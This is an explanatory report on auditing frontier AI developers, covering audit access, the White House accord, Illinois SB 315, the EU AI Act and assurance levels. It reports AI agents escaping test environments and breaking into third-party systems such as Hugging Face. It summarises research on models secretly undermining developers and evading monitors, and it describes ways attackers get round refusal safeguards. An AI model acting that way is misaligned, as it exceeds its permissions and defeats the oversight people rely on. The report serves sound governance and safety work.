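# Auditing advanced AI systems: what to check, who does it, how other countries can trust it, and whether governments should give it priority

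## What an AI audit is and what it needs to see

An AI audit checks an AI developer's claims and practices against stated criteria and ends in a reasoned conclusion. The auditor relies partly on non-public information, such as internal test results, logs and interviews with staff. Auditors have long done similar work on company accounts, food and consumer products. AI auditing is newer, and recent proposals mostly concern the few companies that build the most capable systems.

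Those systems are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the best capability of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the cut-off at one year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. It uses capability rather than computing power or money spent because capability bears more directly on risk. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. They contain what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. "Compute" means the chips and processing used to train and run models.

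Many frontier developers also publish a safety framework, their own rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. Some report on how they are doing against those rules. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons and a section on what the company redacts.

### One claim, checked three ways

Suppose a developer announces that its new model refuses dangerous requests in biology.

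The published statement is evidence only that the company made the claim. It is still somewhat useful, because customers and regulators can hold the company to it later. But a reader cannot tell which requests the company counted as dangerous, how many it tried, or whether it tested the same model it sells.

An evaluation is a test of a model's abilities or behaviour. If an outside tester writes 500 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all, standard statistics put its failure rate below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. That figure assumes the 500 are a random sample of the requests that matter, which they almost certainly are not. Someone who wants to grow a pathogen will keep trying, by rephrasing, splitting the question into harmless-looking parts or pretending to work at a vaccine laboratory. The result also covers only one version of the model on one day, and Brundage and colleagues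 warn that changes to a system can make a sound finding misleading within days or weeks.

An audit uses evaluations as one source of evidence. The auditor first turns a claim such as "the model refuses dangerous requests" into one that can be tested, by specifying the categories of request, the version of the model, the rate of failure, and the amount of effort by the attacker. The auditor can then compare the test questions with the company's confidential account of how an attacker might use the model, rerun some of the internal tests, and look for results that the company left out. The auditor can also ask staff who can switch the safeguards off, and check the logs to see whether anyone did. The auditor might conclude that the claim holds for the public product, on a given date, against users of moderate skill, but fails for a special version that a few customers get. The audit protocol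 is the written procedure that sets out what the auditor checks, what access and tests the auditor uses, and how the auditor reports the results. The assurance level is how much confidence the conclusion deserves, which depends on the auditor's access and on how far the auditor relied on statements from the developer without checking them.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits before the science can support them. Companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. To address the first problem, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge a company against the law, industry practice and its own policies as well as its claims, because a company that says only "we thought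 about safety before deploying this system" leaves little to verify. This does not solve the second problem. Where no good test exists, an auditor may be able to assess little more than how coherent the developer's argument is.

### Who does the checking

In an internal audit, a company's own staff check its products. They know the systems well and can see a great deal. But *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points out that companies rarely share the results and that outsiders do not regard such audits as independent. Staff may also be punished for unwelcome findings. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) says Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models.

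Customers can also check a model. A hospital, for example, might test how the model handles biology questions before signing a contract, or hire someone to do it. Such a check usually covers whether the supplier has met the contract's terms, and the hospital may well care most that the model answers its doctors properly. The people an engineered disease would harm are not party to the contract, so the check may not cover the risk to them.

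A third-party auditor is neither the developer nor its customer and has no stake in the result, but the literature uses these labels inconsistently. Raji and colleagues call the customer's check a "second party" audit, and count as "third party" an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose, even if the company under audit engages it. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) instead counts any auditor under contract to the company as second party, and a third party has no contract with it at all. Under a voluntary White House accord, six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Those auditors could be third parties under Raji and colleagues' definition but would be second parties under the one in *Going pro?*. Readers can therefore learn little from the label unless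 they also know who chose the auditor and who pays.

Verification between states is a different undertaking. An audit asks whether a developer's claims are true and whether it meets the criteria. Verification asks whether another country is keeping to agreed rules, and the party that needs convincing may distrust the developer, its government and the auditor alike. Take the refusal claim again. An auditor could confirm it for the model that the company put forward. A rival state would also want to know whether a second copy, without the safeguards, is running in a data centre that nobody declared. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, the difficulty of confirming that nothing important is missing from what the auditor saw. They reserve the term "treaty-grade verification" for findings that would hold up even if the audited party took every chance to deceive. (They also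 use plain "verification" for checking any single claim; here the word keeps its diplomatic sense.)

### Why publication does not settle the claim

It would be reckless for developers to publish everything for public scrutiny when the material concerns dangerous biology. A full list of the requests that a model must refuse, with the reason each one matters, would help an attacker work out what to learn. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of their threat models (their accounts of who might do harm and by what route) for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Training methods are also trade secrets, and a precise description of a safeguard can help people get round it.

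Even with complete disclosure, most readers could not judge whether a given answer from a model would bring an attacker closer to a working weapon. That takes a specialist, as does judging other risks. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments with access to material that the public lacks. In May METR (2026) examined the argument in Anthropic's February report about catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR also published an updated version of its review, which anticipated changes that it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

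The developer also chooses what to publish, and it can mislead readers with true statements. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement is literally true of 1.97, but few readers would have guessed that figure from it. After reading the private version, METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The developer in the biology example could similarly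 mislead readers by publishing its refusal rate for blunt requests and leaving out the rate for disguised ones.

Outside review doesn't remove this problem, because the company may still control what the reviewer publishes. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's findings, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers. That may well be right, but an outsider cannot tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or spares the company embarrassment. As a partial remedy, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings relied on the redacted material. Such terms vary between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's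 Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication altogether, though it made no redactions.

Verma and colleagues distinguish transparency, the availability of information about a system, from auditability, the capacity of a system and the processes around it to be evaluated independently and systematically. A developer could keep its biology safeguards secret from the public and still be auditable if it keeps good records and lets an auditor read them. An auditor would have little to check at a company that publishes a great deal but logs nothing.

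### What an auditor may ask to see

Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of material, and few audits would call for all of them. These are the main ones, with their bearing on the refusal claim:

- The model as customers get it, with every safeguard on: does it refuse?
- A version with few safeguards: how much could it help an attacker if the refusals failed?
- Permission to train the model further: does a little extra training strip the refusals out?
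- Weights and internal activity: does the model still hold the knowledge that it declines to share?
- Training documents and data summaries: what did the developer teach the model about biology, and about refusing?
- Earlier and sibling versions: did the refusals weaken from one release to the next?
- Internal test results, with the questions, scoring rules and raw outputs: did the company report all of them?
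- System logs and monitoring tools: what happens when real users try?
- Compute records: do the training runs in the logs match those that the company declared?
- Policies, board minutes and approval emails: who decided that the safeguards were good enough, and on what evidence?
- Interviews with staff and executives: does daily practice match the documents?
- Complaints and reports from users and outside researchers: has somebody already found a way through?
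- Public statements and regulatory filings: what exactly did the company promise?

### From biased algorithms to frontier developers

Early AI audits mostly examined the decisions of a single, relatively narrow system. Verma and colleagues give the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which in 2016 reported racial bias in COMPAS, a tool that the US justice system used to predict reoffending. The later Gender Shades audit exposed a gap in official testing of face recognition. According to *Outsider Oversight*, a 2022 paper by Raji and colleagues, the US standards agency had for years overlooked that the technology misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. *Outsider Oversight* drew on audits in finance, health and environmental regulation to argue that audits of algorithms would achieve little unless the surrounding institutions were carefully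 designed, including auditors' independence and access to data. By early 2026, audits had expanded to cover whole companies and different risks, and auditors had deeper access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

Supporters of giving AI audits government priority expect that laws and treaties on AI will need a trustworthy way to check whether developers comply. Brundage and colleagues propose audits for this purpose. Because the auditors and the most demanding methods are not yet ready, supporters argue that governments should build that capacity now, before any law or treaty depends on it.

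## Which audits laws and public pledges already call for

Illinois is the first US state to make frontier developers hire an outside auditor every year, and that duty starts only in 2028. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors sooner, but they face no penalty if they fail to. Most other rules require developers to publish information about themselves, or give a government some means of testing their models. This was the position in early December 2026:

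| Measure | Who it covers | Outside check | Access, and who sees the result | Start | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceX | External auditor or evaluator assesses whether safety controls work as intended; no set frequency | Access unspecified; reports go to a committee of the company's board | Hire auditor by 31 December 2026 | None |
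| June 2026 executive order | Developers that volunteer | Government tests of advanced cyber abilities | Up to 30 days with the model; benchmarks are classified | Framework due 1 August 2026 | None in the order |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Independent third party audits compliance every year | The act has rules on auditors' access and on publishing results | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
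| California SB 53 | Much the same developers | No compulsory audit | The public sees what the developer publishes | 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same developers | No compulsory audit | The public sees what the developer publishes | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act (2024 text) | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Providers test their own models; the Commission can run its own evaluation | The Commission can demand access, including to source code | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

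### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. More recent White House statements name SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six.

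The accord is very short. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes two pages, one of them for signatures. It commits each company that trains and deploys frontier models to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
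2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The concern about hacking came from recent incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into third-party systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

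Only the third layer resembles an audit, and its scope is narrow. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text, under which the outsider assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". If a company designed its biology safeguards to catch only blunt requests, an auditor could truthfully report that they operate as intended, even though a patient attacker would get past them with disguised ones. The accord leaves the company to judge whether the design is good enough. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) blurred this point by describing auditors assessing whether the AI systems themselves work as their designers intended, which would be a much bigger job.

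The auditor's findings go to the board committee, which can choose whether to act on them. None of the four layers sends the findings to the government or the public.

The accord also has no legal force. According to Mascellino, Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, a view that many supporters of compulsory audits reject. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, which could matter more than the accord if Congress later writes them into a statute.

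### The December deadlines

The September text had no dates. The companies agreed to some at a 3 December meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force began work in October with a 120-day deadline and told the companies to report incidents.

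Semafor broke the news of the deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes its report, which still calls the accord "nonbinding" but judges that the meeting "adds heft" to it. The White House then published the commitments:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls.
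- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

Oddly, companies are to hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards for the controls those auditors will assess. An auditor could use January to help shape the standards, which might improve them, but it would then be judging work it had helped to produce. As Stan points out, there is also no date by which an auditor must finish. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, receive nothing from the auditor for two years and still have met the deadline.

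The wording has also changed. The September text refers to an "independent external auditor or evaluator". Under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026), the companies would hire "an external auditor to monitor model safety". The later version drops "independent", and "monitor" suggests continuing work, whereas "assess" suggests a judgement at one point in time. This may just be loose drafting for a social media post, but a company that wanted to do the minimum could choose whichever version suited it.

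### Early access for the US government

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 instead has the government do the testing. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies must also work with developers to design a voluntary framework, which was due by 1 August according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump signs executive order establishing AI cybersecurity and frontier model framework* (2026).

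The framework would let a developer ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered, give the government access to that model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early. Those 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the public release could be some time later. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

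For checking a developer's claims, the order has obvious limits. Its benchmarks cover cyber abilities, so a claim about refusing dangerous biology requests would go untested unless the agencies chose to look further. They would be testing the model, with no right to see the company's logs or question its staff. And because the process is classified, outsiders may never learn what the tests found or even where the threshold lies. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that the policy was about cybersecurity and national security, with safety in the broader sense a lesser concern. The Commerce Department already had a centre for testing AI models, called CAISI, but a spokesperson would not explain to Axios' *AI+ Government* why it had no role in the order. (The order does require agencies to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the body that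 houses CAISI.)

Developers can also decline to take part. The order's section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence or clearance before release, and Axios noted that the administration is relying on voluntary cooperation. Because the order attaches no consequence to a worrying result, it would not stop a developer from releasing a model on schedule after testing showed that it was alarmingly good at hacking.

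### Illinois: an annual audit by law

The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the Act's annual audit requirement as a significant step beyond what California and New York require.

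The audit duty applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The Daily Herald reports that the law concerns models trained with massive computing power. A small company with an equally dangerous model would therefore not need an audit, though LegiScan's summary indicates that it would still have to report critical safety incidents.

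Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly lists what the framework has to cover, and several items would give an auditor something definite to check:

- How does the company review its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house?
- How does it use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them?
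- What protects the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering, including by insiders?
- How does it identify and respond to critical safety incidents?
- Which internal governance practices make sure that all this happens?

The item on third parties is separate from the annual audit. For example, a company might hire a biology laboratory to test a model before release, and the auditor would later check whether the company had done what it promised in its framework.

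A version of the Illinois bill considered before enactment defined "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident had to involve one of several listed behaviours, such as expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This definition excludes ordinary harms like biased hiring decisions, so an Illinois audit will have little in common with the early audits of algorithms like COMPAS.

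Lawyers differ in how they describe what is audited. DLA Piper (2026) refers to audits of AI models, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to safety audits of them. Levi and colleagues, like Latham & Watkins, describe an audit of the developer's compliance. A safety audit of the biology model would test whether it refuses dangerous requests, while a compliance audit would check whether the company ran the tests it had promised to run. Since the company writes its own framework, it could pass a compliance audit by promising little. Publishing the framework gives some protection, because competitors, journalists and regulators can see if it is weak and complain about it.

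The act requires developers to file disclosure statements with the state and respect new whistleblower protections from 1 January 2027. The framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If developers have all of 2028 to complete their first audit, the results may not appear until two and a half years after the governor signed the law, and frontier models will have changed a great deal by then.

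Some information will reach the state sooner through developers' own reports. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) adds that large developers must send the agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries could be valuable because the public has no other view of a model that a company never releases.

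LegiScan's summary mentions rules for the audit on access, reporting, retention and publication, as well as an exemption from the state's freedom of information law for specified material. How much the public learns will depend on how companies and officials use that exemption. Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings suggest that companies may use it freely.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so private citizens cannot sue under it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those sums are about 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and trivial for the largest developers. Companies probably comply more because they fear a public finding against them, or losing cautious customers, than because of the fine.

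### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, both from late 2025, served as models for the Illinois law. DLA Piper finds the three very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audit requirement. All three require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

California's law requires a large developer's framework to address the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the developer's reports on new models must disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. A company can comply by reporting that they were involved only slightly. Developers still have some reason to bring in outsiders, because reporting little involvement looks bad if a competitor reports more, but the law does not require an independent check of the rest of what they publish.

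Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups both laws with parts of the EU's AI Act as rules that generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks. In the earlier example, the developer would still be the one announcing that its model refuses dangerous requests, but it would face a legal penalty for breaking the rules. The penalty makes the announcement more credible, but it makes false statements risky mainly where someone can discover them. That person is usually an employee, which is the reason for the whistleblower protections.

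Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in these states as well as everywhere else. By that reasoning, the Illinois audit could have national reach. A company has only one set of weights and one safety team, so an auditor's findings about them would apply wherever the company operates.

### The European Union, Britain and China

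The EU's AI Act gives a public authority stronger powers of inspection than any of the American measures above. As adopted in 2024, it places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and document the results, but they can do this themselves.

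The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the provider's documents do not settle whether the provider is complying or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, and can ask for source code. The fines can also be much larger. A company with $50 billion in annual turnover could owe up to $1.5 billion, compared with $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois. But the Commission does not have to inspect providers every year, so a provider might go a long time without an inspection.

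Outside evaluators have a more regular role under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025 that providers can follow to show that they comply with the act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models alongside their own staff. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be acceptably safe, or if it searches early and cannot find anyone suitable. The second exception is realistic because few qualified evaluators exist, but it also means that a shortage of them weakens the duty. That supports the argument for training evaluators before the law depends on them.

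Britain relies heavily on its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models with the agreement of their developers. The institute has more expertise than most private auditors. Like the American agencies, it mainly examines the model rather than everything the company claims.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment for services open to the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people. Providers of these services must also file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Much of this concerns what a chatbot may say. The measures do not apply to models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in China, whereas the Illinois law expressly covers internal use.

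### What "independent" and "access" leave open

The accord uses the word "independent" for both the auditor and the board committee but gives no test for either. The clause on auditors leaves open whether a company could hire a firm that also sells it consulting services, hire one in which it holds shares, or dismiss the auditor after a bad report. Illinois uses the phrase "independent third party", but the developer retains that party and so presumably chooses and pays it. Under the strict definition in *Going pro?*, which excludes anyone under contract to the company, every auditor that Illinois requires would be a second party. California and Virginia have started work on registering or licensing auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, and this could eventually provide a firmer test.

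The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" leaves another gap. A company could meet the September commitment by having a testing firm send its model some prompts and report the scores, without anyone reading logs or interviewing engineers.

The depth of access is even less clear. The accord does not specify how much access auditors should get. The June order provides for "access to covered frontier models", which could mean typing questions into a finished product or studying the weights for a month. It leaves the agencies to settle the terms when they design the framework. The Illinois law does address auditors' access, but a compliance audit may require little contact with the model. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for these laws, argues that auditors need access to a developer's internal systems. An auditor who signs a contract under the accord this December will have to negotiate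 that access with the company paying for the audit.

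## Deciding what to check and how much certainty to aim for

Before negotiating access, an auditor has to decide what to check and how certain the conclusion needs to be. Three weeks of testing might establish that a model refuses most dangerous biology requests. Finding out whether anyone at the company runs a copy without the safeguards could take months and would require access to the company's computing records.

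### Four kinds of risk

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover harms that someone can link directly to what a company did or failed to do. They sort these into four categories. In January 2026 they also compared the categories with what company policies and recent rules covered:

| Risk | Examples | Company policies | California and New York laws | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
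| Intentional misuse | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended behaviour | An AI agent permanently deletes important files; a model resists human control | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Information security | Thieves copy the weights; an insider sabotages a model | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Emergent social effects | Emotional dependence on a chatbot, AI-induced psychosis, help with self-harm | Partly | Not at all | Partly |

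An auditor who checked a company only against its own policy and those two state laws would have little to say about chatbots that make lonely people dependent on them.

To test the list, Brundage and colleagues went through the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Every incident fitted one of the categories except those that did not involve a frontier model, such as incidents with Waymo's self-driving cars, and those that did little damage, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning. This gives the list only limited support, because the catastrophes that worry people most have not happened and so are not in any database.

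The list excludes slower changes to society, like people losing skills they hand over to AI. These may turn out to be serious, but an auditor would struggle to trace them to one company's decisions.

### Turning a worry into claims

An auditor needs claims specific enough that a finding could disprove them. "Could this model help somebody build a weapon?" is a reasonable worry, but it is too general to test in this way.

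Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, did this for the worry that a model might secretly undermine the people who build it. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

1. Training did not reward the model for undermining its developers.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
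3. The model never tried it while in use inside the company.
4. The company would detect any reasoning by the model about doing so.

The claim that the model never tried depends heavily on the claim about detection. One log entry could refute the first claim, but a year of clean logs is weak evidence for it if the company's monitors cannot recognise an attempt. An auditor should therefore test the monitors before relying on clean logs.

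### A worked example

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, explains in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that safety frameworks typically work in two stages. The developer first tests whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Forum gives "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development" as an example of the claims this process produces.

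An auditor might split that sentence into six claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Test | Finding that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company tested every version that it supplies | Release records; list of special versions for customers | Compare answers from the tested and supplied versions | A customer has a version that nobody tested |
| The tests cover the hardest steps in making a weapon | The company's confidential threat model; test questions and scoring rules | Biosecurity specialists draw up their own list of hard steps | The company has no test for a step on the specialists' list |
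| Without safeguards, the model gives a novice little help | Raw results from a version with few safeguards | Rerun a sample, then try harder to draw out the knowledge | Novices with the model beat novices with a search engine by more than an agreed margin |
| With safeguards on, users cannot get such help | Filter settings; logs; reports of the company's own attacks | Specialists attack the product for an agreed number of hours | One repeatable method produces a usable answer |
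| Thieves and insiders cannot get round the safeguards | List of people who can reach the weights; alarm records | Security testers try to copy a dummy file out of the weight storage | The file gets out, or no alarm goes off |
| The people who approved the release knew the results | Minutes, emails and dated test reports | Interview the approvers separately | They approved it before the results arrived, or never saw a bad one |

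The auditor should fill in the last column before starting. Otherwise it is too easy to look at a bad result and decide that it was never important. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions and the criteria for success in advance, as scientists do with experiments.

The Forum's sentence could be false even if the product is reasonably safe. Without its safeguards, the model might give novices substantial help with a weapon, even if nobody can get past the safeguards in the product. This matters because a thief with the weights can run the model without any safeguards. If the model really lacks the knowledge, theft is much less of a worry, at least for biology. An auditor therefore can't decide how much security to expect until the tests of the unprotected model are done.

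Some words in the sentence will also cause arguments. "Meaningfully" has to be defined with a number, and a company and its auditor could disagree in good faith about which one. The choice of test also matters. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) concedes that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

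Promises about conduct are easier to split into parts that an auditor can check. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators" (quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges, 2026). An auditor could check "ongoing" by asking for the end date in the contract, and "employee-like" by comparing the evaluators' computer permissions with those of an ordinary safety researcher. If the researchers use a monitoring tool every day that the evaluators can't open, the company has broken its promise.

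### Why the auditor looks at the whole company

Several claims in the biology example concern the company more than the model. An auditor could examine a model perfectly and still mislead everyone about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error: drawing the wrong conclusion by treating one part, or a simplified version, as if it were the whole. They describe four ways to make it:

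- The auditor tests the best-behaved system. The public chatbot refuses biology requests, but a research version down the hall does not.
- The configuration changes. The weights stay the same, but an engineer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool, and the old result no longer applies.
- Safe parts make an unsafe whole. A model refuses a dangerous request, but answers the same request when a user splits it across several chats.
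- The company protects the product and neglects the weights. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

The auditor should therefore look at models and the software around them, at computing hardware, and at governance, meaning who makes decisions and how. Hardware matters partly because a company needs chips to run a secret model. If it can't account for its chips, it may be hiding something, or it may not fully know what its staff are doing. Looking at governance helps the auditor judge how far to trust everything else. For example, a risk assessment deserves less trust if its author's bonus depended on the release date.

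A recent incident supports the wider scope. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to let evaluators assess how they train, deploy and oversee their models.

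A wider audit costs more and could easily become shallow, but not every part of a company needs checking equally often. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, estimate that audits of models are expensive and go out of date quickly, because attackers keep finding new methods. Audits of governance are cheaper and stay current for longer. A company might therefore have its board procedures audited once a year and its models after every major change. Governance audits can't replace model audits, because a well-run committee can still approve a dangerous model if it relies on bad tests.

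### Checking the company itself

**Records.** The auditor, not the company, should choose which records to read. If one release record in twenty lacks a proper approval, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such record. Sampling does not help if someone has already removed the worst records. The auditor can check for this by comparing records that different teams keep. For example, every large training run in the computing records should have a matching entry in the list of models.

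**Interviews.** Interviews can help the auditor learn whether staff follow the written policies. For example, the auditor can ask engineers, security staff and product managers separately who can approve an exception to the release rules. If they give three different names, the company has a problem even if nobody is lying. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that none of the existing audit schemes checks what staff understand. This gap will matter more as AI does more of the research. A manager might truthfully say that a safeguard passed its review even though nobody at the company can explain how it works.

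**Security.** *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists several methods for checking security, including code reviews and penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break in. It also warns that security standards for AI have multiplied while regulators still lack practical ways to verify that companies follow them. A certificate is therefore weak evidence, and an auditor would learn more from watching a tester try to reach the model's weights with an ordinary employee's password. Companies often hire security testers under a separate contract, so Brundage and colleagues insist that the lead auditor see those results too.

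The auditor needs a complete list of **models used only inside the company**, including abandoned experiments that are still running. For each one, the auditor should ask what it can do without human approval and whether anyone monitors it. In September 2026, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended starting with how companies monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned with their developers' intentions. These are sensible places to start, because an agent with permission to change the company's own code could do damage long before customers use it.

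Tracing one past release decision from beginning to end can reveal more than reading every policy. The auditor picks a release, preferably one that was rushed or had a test result close to a threshold, and puts the evidence in order by date. The auditor then checks what the framework required at the time, when the test results arrived, and who read them. The auditor also checks whether anyone objected, what happened to the objection, and whether the company changed the threshold after seeing the score. Some changes have good reasons, but the auditor should expect to find those reasons in records from the time, not hear them for the first time in an interview.

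Many large firms have an internal audit team that checks the company's controls and reports directly to the board. Gomez and colleagues describe three ways for AI developers to set one up: with their own staff, with an outside firm, or with an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. They favour the mixed arrangement because the company can keep its most sensitive information among a few insiders and still draw on outside expertise.

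Such a team is not independent enough to reassure outsiders on its own, but its work can still save an outside auditor a lot of time. The auditor could repeat a few of the team's checks, including some that found nothing wrong, and if the results match, rely more on the rest. The auditor should also read the findings that management rejected. A team that has never found anything serious, or whose head the chief executive can dismiss at will, deserves much less trust.

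### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues divide assurance into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The figures below are their January 2026 estimates, and they call the costs very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
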